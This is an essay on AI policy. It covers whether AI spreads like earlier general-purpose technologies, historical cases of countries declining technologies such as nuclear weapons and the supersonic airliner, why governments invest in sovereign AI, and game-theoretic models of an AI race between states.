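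### Does AI fit the pattern?

Drezner objects that the theory is of little use if people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. About twenty years ago, for example, many people expected nanotechnology to transform the economy. Ding answers that patents citing machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of fields than those citing biotechnology patents, which suggests that AI has more general uses. Few people would now dispute that AI is a general-purpose technology.

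How quickly AI will change the economy is much more controversial. Ding expects it to take several decades, as it did with computers and electricity. He says that people in the American national security community most often object that AI is different, because an intelligence explosion could speed up this process.

That objection combines two claims. The first is that automated research will make AI improve faster, which by itself doesn't lead hospitals or building firms to use it. The second is that AI will do the work of installing itself. If adoption in 1900 was limited by a shortage of people who knew how to rearrange a factory, then AI that can do the rearranging removes that limit. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might replace workers so fast that its ability to copy itself becomes the main driver of its spread. A country's engineering schools would then matter less and its supply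 of compute more.

Ding replies that people will still have to monitor and deploy these systems, and that organisations will still have to change how they work. Managers may resist, and new equipment takes time to build. However, he doesn't think either view is definitively right, and wants the debate to draw on both history and what people in the AI laboratories can see.

The value of a lead in inventing AI depends on how long AI takes to spread. Suppose one country invents a technology and needs 30 years to spread it through its economy. A rival gets it six months later but needs only 20 years, so it finishes nine and a half years earlier. If AI sped up adoption tenfold in both countries, they would need 3 years and 2 years, and the rival would still finish six months earlier. At twenty times the speed, they would tie. The inventor would win only if it could spread AI through its whole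 economy in less than 18 months. These numbers are made up, and the inventor would do better if its lead grew over time. But they suggest that AI would have to spread extremely fast for a half-year lead like America's to outweigh a rival's better adoption.

Some AI use has spread quickly. *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*, from the Austrian university IT:U and collaborators, describes a model trained to recognise AI-written code in 30 million contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. In the United States, the AI-assisted share of programming in Python, a popular language, rose from about 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% at the end of 2024. Electricity took far longer to reach a similar share of factories. But programming is one of the easiest places for AI to start, because the work is already on a computer and programmers can often test the result immediately.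 The productivity gains also went mainly to experienced developers, as Ding would expect if skills still matter.

More adoption figures for programmers won't settle the question, because both sides expect them to be high. Better evidence would come from elsewhere:

- **Productivity outside software.** If AI can install itself, output per hour in places like hospitals, construction firms and local government should speed up within a few years of capable AI agents becoming available. If Ding is right, most of that growth will wait until organisations have been through a long period of rearrangement.
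- **Adoption without engineers.** Ding's theory predicts that firms and regions with few technical staff will lag. If they catch up quickly just by buying AI agents, skill infrastructure has lost much of its importance.
- **Countries using the same models.** If adopters with good training and management keep pace with the countries that build the models, then diffusion matters most. If the builders pull away from equally good adopters, the advantage lies in owning the models or the compute.

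### What follows for each kind of country

Diffusion theory suggests that a leading power would lose less by slowing down. If most of the gains from existing AI are still to come, the United States or China could delay its next frontier model by a year and lose little, as long as it stayed close to the frontier and kept spreading the AI it had through its economy. The delay would be much riskier if AI could deploy itself within months.

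Ding thinks the United States is well placed to win a long contest over adoption. He told The New Bazaar that 159 American universities had at least one researcher who published at a leading AI conference in 2020–21, compared with 29 in China. China also trailed in adopting cloud computing and industrial software. He therefore thinks American policy puts too much effort into stopping inventions from leaking to China and too little into training people. The university figures are old, though, and China's lead in installing factory robots suggests it can spread some technologies very well.

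Ding's theory is somewhat encouraging for a middle power that buys its AI. The United States did not need the world's best chemists to profit from chemistry, and Ding argues that even the most advanced economies get most of their productivity advances from abroad. He recommends openness to trade and a broad base of engineering training, including Canadian-style internships that universities and companies fund together. But his theory is about which large country leads. Switzerland is rich and efficient without being a great power. A similar country could adopt AI well and keep its economic weight but still depend heavily on its suppliers.

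A country that neither invents nor adopts does badly under both theories, because it has no new industry to export from and its productivity falls further behind each year. Many such countries are poor and would adopt AI if they could. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, warns that low-income and lower-middle-income countries may gain less because they have few of the knowledge-intensive services where AI helps most and lack digital infrastructure, skills and finance. The World Bank warns of "premature de-professionalization", in which developing countries that lag in adoption have less room to create high-skilled, well-paid work. These countries have time to train people and extend their power grids and internet connections if AI takes decades to spread, but if it takes only a few years, most of them will still be doing this when richer countries have reorganised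 around AI.

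## What happened to countries that declined earlier technologies?

The great powers in Ding's history all wanted steam, electricity and computers, and differed mainly in how well they spread them. Outright refusals are rarer. Sweden gave up a nuclear weapons programme in 1968, and Japan has stopped short of building a bomb for decades. The United States cancelled a supersonic airliner in 1971, while Britain and France continued with theirs. According to a popular story, Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1867) gave up guns. Qing China, by contrast, fell far behind in military technology in the nineteenth century and suffered badly for it.

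### Sweden and the bomb

Swedish commanders asked for a study of nuclear weapons within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Sweden belonged to no alliance, and the Soviet Union was across the Baltic Sea. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) reports that defence researchers aimed for 100 tactical weapons, which the army could use against an invasion. A state company would build reactors that produced electricity and plutonium. By 1955 the researchers thought a Swedish bomb was technically feasible.

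Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first favoured building a Swedish bomb, but the question divided his party, and in 1956 he persuaded its board to postpone the decision. The delay suited both sides, because opponents had time to campaign and scientists could continue their work as "protection research", which was officially about surviving a nuclear attack but in practice included weapon design. Public support for a Swedish bomb fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965. The armed forces also became less enthusiastic. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, and the air force worried that the bomb would take money from its new fighter.

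American pressure also mattered. Sweden had chosen reactors that ran on natural uranium and heavy water so that it could make plutonium without importing fuel. In the late 1950s the United States cut the price of enriched uranium but required buyers to promise not to use it for weapons. This made reactors that used enriched uranium cheaper to run, and Sweden switched to them. It had also come to depend on American missile technology.

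In 1960 the US National Security Council decided that America should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government, but Swedish commanders seem to have concluded that the American "nuclear umbrella" now covered them. Sweden gave up its plans for a bomb partly because of this belief.

Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, committing itself not to acquire nuclear weapons. At the time it had no plant for extracting plutonium, no secure supply of heavy water and no aircraft ready to carry a bomb, but it could have produced weapons within a few years, as Jonter found in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010). Sweden stayed rich, kept building its own fighters, became influential in disarmament talks and was not invaded. This is only weak evidence that declining nuclear weapons was safe,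 since the Soviet Union might have left Sweden alone whether or not it had them. In 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sweden joined NATO and got a formal security guarantee.

### Japan's way of keeping the option

Nuclear latency means having the materials and skills to build a bomb without having built one. Sweden's latency was largely left over from a programme it had dropped, whereas Japan has maintained its own for decades. In *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, Samuels and Schoff describe Japan's policy as having two parts.

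Japan declined nuclear weapons while relying on American protection and keeping the ability to build its own. In 1965 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato asked the United States to promise to use nuclear weapons against China if war broke out, and President Johnson agreed. Two years later Sato announced that Japan would not possess or make nuclear weapons, or allow them into the country, though he privately called these principles "nonsense". A 1969 foreign ministry study recommended that Japan keep the "economic and technical potential" for nuclear weapons whether or not it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

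In a 1971 memo, Takuya Kubo, a senior Japanese defence official, explained how Japan could benefit from being able to build a nuclear bomb without actually building one. Kubo thought a bomb would have little military value, because Japan was so small and crowded that it would lose more than it gained in any nuclear exchange. But if Japan could build one, the Americans would worry about nuclear weapons spreading and would want to keep protecting it. The ability was therefore meant to influence Japan's ally more than its enemies. In 2022, IRSEM, a French military research institute, still described it as a diplomatic lever.

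At the end of 2011 Japan owned 44.3 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which 9.3 tonnes were in Japan and the rest in France and Britain. One American expert thought the plutonium in Japan was enough for 1,000 weapons. Yet estimates of how quickly Japan could build nuclear weapons range from under six months to at least a decade. The short estimates tend to be for a single bomb and the long ones for an arsenal that could survive a first strike. Japan had enough plutonium but lacked warhead designs, reliable missiles, a command system and a test site.

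The civilian energy programme paid for most of this. Japan kept reprocessing fuel and developing fast breeder reactors long after the United States had abandoned breeders as too costly and dangerous. Energy independence was a motive in its own right. Samuels and Schoff acknowledge that the scholar Llewelyn Hughes rejects the term "hedging" for what Japan did.

Going without nuclear weapons didn't stop Japan from becoming the world's second-largest economy, but it left the country with less control over its own defence. Only an American president can decide whether to use nuclear weapons to defend Japan, and Japanese officials have long wondered whether one would risk Los Angeles to save Tokyo.

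### The supersonic airliner

The American supersonic transport (SST) is the closest of these cases to a leading power slowing down, because the United States led the world in civil aviation when Britain and France announced Concorde in November 1962. Najeeb Halaby, head of the Federal Aviation Agency, warned President Kennedy that a successful Concorde would end American leadership, cause the loss of more than 50,000 jobs and perhaps make the country dependent on foreign suppliers for supersonic military aircraft. Kennedy launched the SST program in June 1963. Horwitch (1982), in *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program*, traces how the program's supporters used this warning for the next eight years.

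Most senior officials didn't believe it. A cabinet-level committee led by Defense Secretary Robert McNamara concluded in 1966 that Concorde's direct operating costs would be 25% higher than the American plane's, and its members generally thought a delay of two or three years was tolerable. The airlines were less willing to wait. TWA's president told the committee that he would "love to skip the Concorde" but could not wait more than eighteen months for an American alternative. Stephen Enke, an economist who advised McNamara, travelled to Paris and London to discuss slowing both programmes in proportion, but someone leaked his views to the British press and nothing came of the idea.

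Horwitch concludes that the threat of foreign competition never persuaded the US government to speed up its supersonic transport (SST) program, but helped the program survive strong criticism. By 1971, concerns about sonic booms, airport noise and possible damage to the ozone layer had turned the aircraft into a mass political issue, and both houses of Congress voted to stop funding it.

Britain and France won the race to build a supersonic airliner, but they lost money on it. *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat*, in Time, reported that they had spent about $1.8 billion of public money by the time the big American airlines were giving up their options on the plane. They built only 20 Concordes, and the Soviet Union built 17 of its rival Tu-144, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*. The Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. American Heritage argues that the United States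 saved itself from a commercial disaster by losing the race. Europe's serious challenge to Boeing came later, from Airbus's subsonic jets.

Cancelling the American supersonic transport (SST) in 1971 was partly good judgement and partly luck. McNamara's committee correctly expected Concorde to be late and expensive. But McNamara also predicted that the American SST would be "far more successful commercially", and Boeing's winning design was so uneconomic that the company spent two years replacing it. The United States could have tried again if Concorde had sold well, because American engineers continued supersonic research after 1971 and American firms still made supersonic military jets.

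### Did Tokugawa Japan give up guns?

Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, claimed in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese, who had used firearms on a large scale in the sixteenth century, stopped using them for more than 200 years after 1637. People who hoped for a world without nuclear weapons liked the idea that a country had once chosen to give up a military technology.

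Historians of Japan reject the claim that the country gave up guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, summarises their evidence, much of it from counts by local lords. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants owned more than 1,000 guns, while the warrior class had 200. The 955 households around Shiiba mountain had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 by 1836. After the Shimabara uprising of 1637–38, in which rebels used guns, the local lord confiscated 324 firearms, but his successor returned them in 1639.

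The Japanese gave up fighting with guns much more than they gave up owning them. Peasants used them to hunt and to protect crops. A 1610 ordinance allowed the government to wipe out a whole village if its people used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Lords rarely fired on protesters, because they feared losing their legitimacy.

Japan's shoguns restricted gunmaking and foreign trade, mainly to stop rival lords from rearming. Gun production fell sharply from the late seventeenth century, and designs hardly improved. The flintlock, a more reliable firing mechanism, reached Japan in 1643 but never spread. The policy was safe for two centuries because the shoguns kept the peace at home and no foreign power attacked. Then American steam warships arrived in 1853 and forced Japan to open its ports. The shogunate collapsed within fifteen years, though Japan stayed independent and industrialised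 fast.

### Qing China

Japanese reformers had seen what might happen to Japan, because Britain had already defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–42. Qing soldiers had cannon and matchlock muskets, but British guns were much better, and British steamers could tow warships up Chinese rivers against wind and current. China had to hand over Hong Kong, open five ports to trade and pay 21 million silver dollars. After further defeats, it lost control over its own tariffs and gave up more territory.

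It is hard to find a moment when China chose to go without steam warships. In 1793 the Qianlong emperor refused a British embassy's trade proposal, saying in an often-quoted reply that China had no need of British manufactures, but Britain had no steam warships to offer then. After the mid-eighteenth century the Qing faced no enemy strong enough to make them improve their weapons. A steam navy also required ironworks and engineers, which China didn't have.

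After 1842 China had more of a choice. The scholar Wei Yuan urged the government to learn to build Western ships and guns, but the court did little for nearly two decades. From the 1860s officials built arsenals, shipyards and a modern fleet. Japan, which had started modernizing at about the same time, destroyed that fleet in 1894–95. By then China could buy good ships, but it had much more trouble reforming the army, budget and schools needed to support them.

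### What made refusal safe

Four conditions helped countries decline a technology without losing strategic position: an ally's protection, the ability to build the technology later, a technology that disappointed, and the absence of a dangerous rival nearby. A government can negotiate for an ally's protection and pay to maintain its technical skills, but it has little control over the last two. The Tokugawa shoguns relied on Japan's distance from rivals, which protected the country less once steamships made the journey faster.

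The ability to build later protects a country only if it can finish building before the danger arrives. If a country needs three years to make a bomb but would see a threat coming only two years ahead, an ally has to protect it for the remaining year. This is one reason Japan's ability to build a bomb later worked well alongside American protection. It is also why Japan had a reason to let others see its plutonium, since a secret ability would have given it no leverage over Washington.

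The successful refusals were also narrow. Sweden gave up one weapon but kept its reactors and its aircraft industry, and the United States gave up one airliner but went on making most of the world's others. Qing China lacked steam power and modern metalworking in general, so it had no related industries to fall back on. Five cases can't prove much, especially as people remember them partly because of how they turned out. Still, it makes sense that a country can do without one product more easily than a technology that improves thousands.

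### Does any of this apply to AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is useful throughout the economy, is hard for outsiders to detect, is developed largely by private companies, and advances quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons without having done so, may be a good example.

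A country that could build a nuclear bomb of 1968 design could still deter an attacker with it today, but the frontier of AI keeps moving. Suppose a country has a tenth of the compute needed to train a frontier model, and the amount needed triples every year. If it buys no more, after three years it will have 1/270 of what it needs. Its chips also age within years, whereas plutonium keeps for decades. Its researchers won't learn to train large models if they never do it, and the best of them can move to a foreign company that will let them.

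However, the cost of matching any fixed level of AI is falling, even as the cost of building the best AI rises. If algorithms become three times more efficient every year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, then in three years a country could match today's best model with a twenty-seventh of the compute. That would be enough for a tax office, but it might be useless to an army whose enemy had the newest models.

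Ordinary uses could pay for part of keeping the option to build advanced AI, as electricity did for Japan's nuclear option. Universities can train people on small models, and a data centre that serves hospitals can switch to training AI models in an emergency. But once cheap American fuel was available, Sweden had little commercial reason to keep the kind of reactor that also gave it a route to a bomb. Cheap foreign AI could likewise make a domestic industry look like a waste of money, and the country would lose the ability to build its own without ever deciding to give it up.

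The other conditions apply only partly to AI. Sweden could be protected by an ally's missiles without operating them, but its factories gain nothing from an ally's AI until they adopt it. Distance helps even less, because companies sell AI over the internet. AI as a whole seems unlikely to disappoint as Concorde did, since Concorde's noise and fuel consumption were hard to fix, while AI systems keep improving. A particular AI project could easily disappoint, though, and a government told it must build a national model because its neighbour is building one should remember Halaby's warning.

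A leading power would also find AI harder to stop than an airliner. Congress could end the SST by withholding money because the manufacturers had objected to paying even a quarter of the development cost. It could not stop AI companies that way, because they pay for their own data centres. A US government that stopped would lack the kind of protection Sweden had, since the United States has no stronger ally.

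A middle power that uses AI widely but doesn't train a frontier model has made a narrow refusal, like Sweden's. A country that adopts hardly any AI is closer to Qing China. It would lack the technology in its army, its factories and its tax offices at once, probably without having chosen to.

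## What keeps governments investing when the return is uncertain?

Middle powers increasingly want to do more than buy AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of projects outside the United States and China in which a government spends public money on domestic compute, models or data. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the number of such projects grew from one in January 2023 to 184, in 67 countries, by mid-2026. Governments launched 41 of them in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024. The newcomers include Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea, which have no realistic prospect of training a frontier model.

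Counting projects makes the trend look bigger than it is, because a $4.2 million computing project at the University of Cape Town counts the same as Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud. Forty percent of the countries back only one project. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* attributes about 90% of all disclosed spending to ten countries, and nearly two-thirds to the United Arab Emirates and Japan. These sums include announced plans as well as money governments have already spent. Most countries have invested only small amounts, and their stated reasons for investing are security, jobs, AI that works in their own languages, and fear of losing access to foreign systems.

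### Perceived rivalry

In the 1980s the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states built tax offices and bureaucracies because they had to fight wars. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, applies the idea to AI, arguing that leaders who believe their country is in a contest over AI expand the state's powers to compete. He compared the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, using official statements and policies since 2017 to rate each government on four capacities: directing or restricting companies (coercive), raising money and data (extractive), providing things like research networks and training (delivery), and knowing enough to make good decisions (informational).

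| Country | How its leaders describe the contest | Coercive | Extractive | Delivery | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China is a named rival | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong | Strong |
| Singapore | AI is a matter of national survival | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| France | American and Chinese dominance, but no single rival | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
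| Brazil | Little sense of a contest until 2024 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |

The ratings roughly follow the sense of rivalry. Brazil has no serious regional rival, and its government first linked AI to national sovereignty in July 2024, in a plan worth about $4 billion. Singapore's target is about $10 billion, in an economy roughly a quarter the size of Brazil's. Singapore's much greater wealth per person explains only some of the difference, since France is also rich and Wang puts its public-private funding at a little over €10 billion, in an economy nearly six times as large as Singapore's.

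Wang chose four countries that had all expanded their powers to look for a common cause, so the study can't show what happens when leaders see no contest, or whether some feel threatened and still decline to spend. The evidence for the cause also overlaps with the evidence for the effect. Brazil's 2024 plan both describes a global race and sets out funding for a response, so it doesn't show whether the belief in a race came before the wish to spend. A ministry that already wanted the money might have added the race to help its case.

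The American rating for extractive capacity is especially doubtful. Wang counts the $500 billion Stargate project as money that the American state mobilised. Stargate is a data centre venture by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX, and most of its money is corporate. The US government's own spending on AI is small.

Wang suggests that the fear of falling behind sustains itself. A government with this fear sets up an AI office, whose staff monitor and report on foreign progress, which renews the fear. Spending could continue this way for years without anyone showing that it had paid off. The rival can also be an ally, as with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which each want to be the leading AI power in the Gulf.

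### Who gains from the race story?

If perceptions of rivalry drive spending, it matters who shapes them. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. In April 2026 he and three co-authors published *When the chips are down*, which traces how technology companies have used the story. One of the co-authors summarised the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*:

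- **Money.** In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, warned about China while pressing for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.
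- **Lighter regulation.** In 2024 a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the White House's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in a request to relax copyright rules on training data.

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how companies first used the AI race to argue against new rules and now also use it to argue for subsidies and direct public investment.

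Companies have cited China to argue against regulation, both because it has fewer rules and because it has too many. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if the United States restricted facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors who faced different rules. At one of the hearings that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses, the head of another AI company urged senators not to adopt regulations like China's.

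The same thing has happened with chips. Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that China doesn't build powerful AI first, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Nvidia makes the chips, and Anthropic competes with the models that Chinese companies train on them. A government can believe that America must win and still not know which of these policies to choose.

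China's published plans also give little sign of a race to build AGI. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and never mentions AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Nor has the government tried to pool the country's scarce compute, as a serious state programme to build AGI would require.

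Most of this evidence concerns motives, and people who profit from a claim can still be right. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race are sincere. It is also hard to tell how much the lobbying has affected policy. Nvidia has opposed export controls on chips as misguided, but the US government introduced sweeping ones in October 2022.

### The rivalry is real, whoever profits from it

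The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, treats China's shortage of compute as a weakness that the United States should preserve through export controls. He notes that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek describe limited access to chips as their main constraint. In 2017, the Chinese government announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which it had set independently of American lobbying.

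Fear of China also gives American officials a reason to invest. At a Senate hearing, Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that China was insisting on AI that reinforced the values of the Communist Party. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how officials' concern about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to concern about China. They came to fear that an authoritarian state might reach AGI first and use it to gain an unspecified advantage.

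This reply is convincing about rivalry in general, since the United States and China clearly compete over chips, markets and weapons. It is much less convincing about a race to superintelligence, because there is little public evidence that the Chinese state is in one. The state could join later or already have a secret programme, and some Chinese companies do have the ambition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's primary objective. It also quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh himself as accepting that AI might one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

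The United States doesn't consistently act as if it were in such a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, and now allows Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. These decisions are hard to reconcile with a belief that a few months' lead would settle world politics.

However, people can make a race real by believing in it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which American controls push China to look for leverage over the United States, including around Taiwan. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge collection of essays, treats this effect as a bigger concern than whether the race story is accurate, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. A Chinese official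 who lost access to American chips in 2022 has good reason to pay for domestic ones, whatever Washington's original reason for the controls.

### Sellers who tell every country to build

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told every country to "build your own AI", the Indian news site LatestLY reported. Computer Weekly's *Davos 2026* reported that he compared AI to electricity and roads, and said the building work would bring well-paid jobs for plumbers, electricians and steelworkers. Two months later, Huang (2026) wrote in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* that every country "will build it".

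Huang's company, Nvidia, would supply much of what governments built. CNAS finds Nvidia chips in 45% of the infrastructure projects in its index. Huang's comparison of AI with electricity also supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Every country needs electricity, but many buy their turbines from abroad, and some import part of their power. A country that needs AI likewise has a reason to secure a supply, which may or may not involve building data centres and training models.

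The World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published more cautious advice for the same meeting. They recommended that countries invest locally and work with trusted foreign partners, since few economies could invest in everything as the United States and China do. They also warned that countries that respond slowly risk falling further behind, so even this advice gives governments a reason to start soon.

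It is hard to know how much the sales talk matters. Infrastructure, the kind of project that needs Nvidia's chips, rose from 62% of new projects in the second half of 2025 to 80% in the first half of 2026. But the number of infrastructure projects was already growing quickly before Huang spoke at Davos, and governments that distrust foreign cloud companies have their own reasons to want computing hardware in their own countries. Politicians also seek out sellers. Wang recounts that President Macron personally helped the French developer Mistral arrange a partnership with Nvidia, then praised the deal for strengthening France's technological independence. In CNAS's view, a national data centre shifts a country's dependence from American cloud companies to American chips.

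### When the economy depends on the building

In the United States, the scale of AI construction gives the government a reason to keep supporting it. The largest American technology companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, and most new AI chips go into American data centres. An administration that slowed this construction would probably see lower growth figures within months, while any safety benefit would be hard to show to voters.

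AI investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so growth would slow even if spending levelled off at a high level. Suppose AI investment makes up 2% of an economy and rises by half in a year, adding one percentage point to growth. If companies spend the same amount the next year, it adds nothing, and if they return to the original level, it subtracts about a point. These figures are illustrative and leave out imported chips, which do not count towards American output. The boost to growth does not show that AI is a good investment, because a new data centre adds to output while people are building it, even if it never earns back its cost.

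When companies build with borrowed money, disappointing profits hurt their lenders as well as their shareholders. Losses can spread further if the financing is circular, as when a chip company invests in a customer that uses the money to buy its chips. If that customer fails, the chip company loses both its investment and a buyer.

When borrowing has funded an AI boom, the government has a motive to keep it going, because a sudden stop could turn doubtful loans into losses. But if the profits never arrive, another year of borrowing makes the eventual losses larger. This motive is hard to find in official statements, which usually justify AI spending by citing competition with China or jobs and seldom mention bondholders.

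Most middle powers have no build-out on this scale to protect. Even if they decline to build AI, they can still lose money in an AI crash, since their banks and pension funds hold American shares and bonds.

### Paying to keep the option

A government can also have good reason to spend on AI without knowing what it will be worth. Suppose a middle power can spend $2 billion now on a research team, a modest data centre and a few small models. If it urgently needs AI of its own in five years, it could build what it needs with that experienced team for another $10 billion. Starting from nothing and hiring scarce engineers in a hurry would cost $25 billion. The early spending would therefore save $15 billion later, but only if the need arises.

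The expected cost of spending now is $2 billion plus $10 billion times the chance that the country will need its own AI. The expected cost of waiting is $25 billion times that chance. If the chance is 30%, spending now costs $5 billion on average and waiting costs $7.5 billion. If it is 5%, the costs are $2.5 billion and $1.25 billion. The two are equal at about 13%, so a government can think it will probably never need its own AI and still be right to pay for the option. This result is sensitive to the assumptions.

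| What changes in the example | Chance of need above which spending now pays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| Having its own AI would be worth only $20 billion, so a late starter would not bother | 20% |
| The country must spend the $2 billion twice to keep its skills and chips current | 27% |
| The early work turns out to be useless half the time | 27% |
| Starting late costs $12 billion instead of $25 billion | 100% |
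| The early spending costs $16 billion instead of $2 billion | Never |

How much a country would lose by starting late is probably the most important factor in whether its government keeps investing. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, finds that open-weight models have consistently come close to the frontier within months, and concludes that most countries can get good enough AI without developing frontier models. If that continues, a country that waits can download most of what it needs. The institute qualifies this with "for now" because companies are trying to protect their best models from imitators. Downloading a model also doesn't give a country engineers who have trained one.

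A small option can be cheap. South Korea's SK Telecom trained a 519-billion-parameter model on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips over about 73 days, according to CNAS. That is at most 2.7 million chip-hours, or roughly $8 million at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add a lot, but the total could still be far below $2 billion. Some of these models are useful straight away. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. Apertus is well behind the frontier, but CNAS says the adapted version does this translation better than one of Meta's models.

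Europe's plans are much larger. GZERO Media cites an estimate from the Center for European Policy Analysis that sovereignty in cloud computing and AI could cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years. At that price Europe would be buying the capacity itself, and the possibility of needing it later wouldn't be enough to justify the spending. Europe would need to expect benefits worth about $600 billion.

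The option also has to work in the situation the country bought it for. A data centre full of American chips offers little protection in a dispute with Washington if the country would need more chips to expand. Trained engineers are more useful in that case, as long as they have stayed in the country.

Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. A government that waits a year to spend its $2 billion may learn which chips to buy and whether open-weight models are still keeping up with closed ones. If starting a year later costs only slightly more, waiting could be the better choice. Ministers who justify a project by its option value should be able to estimate how quickly delay raises its cost.

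For a country that uses hardly any AI, the most valuable options are reliable electricity, technical education and a few officials who understand AI contracts. These would be useful even if the country never trained a model. The United States and China already have the teams and data centres that a middle power would have to pay for. If they kept these busy with existing models during a pause, they could restart fairly cheaply. Option value therefore gives them little reason to build at full speed, but it doesn't account for what a rival might do in the meantime.

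Finally, a government has to be willing to let an option expire. It could decide in advance to close a national model project if, say, free foreign models are still as good after three years. Following through would be hard, because the project's staff and suppliers would want it to continue and could probably point to a neighbouring country that had just announced a bigger one.

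## Is a state that holds back alone always worse off?

The United States or China could restart its AI development fairly cheaply after a pause, but its rival might use the pause to overtake it. Officials who worry about this usually say that both countries would be safer if both slowed down, but that either would be worse off if it slowed down alone. Researchers who have tested this reasoning with mathematical models disagree about whether holding back alone can ever leave a country better off, mostly because they make different assumptions about where the danger comes from.

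### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to be safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even when no state wants war or world domination. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the standard account in 1978. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon note that the problem is especially bad when nobody can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. This is often the case with AI. A system that finds software flaws can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and the data centre looks the same from outside either way.

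The security dilemma explains how two states that only want to be safe could end up racing, but it doesn't show that they must. Whether they race depends on how much each state gains by coming first, how much danger the race adds, and how much of that danger one state can remove by itself.

### A race between two equal countries

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first formalised the AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, several teams each decide how much safety to give up for speed. A disaster is equally bad for all of them. "Enmity", a number e between 0 and 1, measures how bad a team thinks it would be for a rival to win, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If S is the chance that the winner's AI is safe and there are n teams, each team's expected payoff is S/n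 + (1 − e)S(n − 1)/n. With an 80% chance of safety, two teams with no enmity each expect 0.8, so they care only about safety. At full enmity each expects 0.4, and either can raise its chance of winning by giving up some safety. If both do this, neither becomes more likely to win, and S falls.

RAND's model is simpler. Two countries each choose either to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. Exactly one of them gets there first. The outcome depends on four quantities:

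- **A** is the value of coming first.
- **B** is the value of coming second, which includes the benefit of adopting the winner's AGI.
- **x** is the chance that a country that holds back still beats one that accelerates. It is less than half. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance.
- **c** is the cost of the danger that acceleration creates, such as losing control of the AI, new weapons or a war. Both countries pay it if either one accelerates.

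Suppose A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| The country's choice | Its rival holds back | Its rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B = 7 | xA + (1 − x)B − c = 5.8 − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c = 8.2 − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c = 7 − c |

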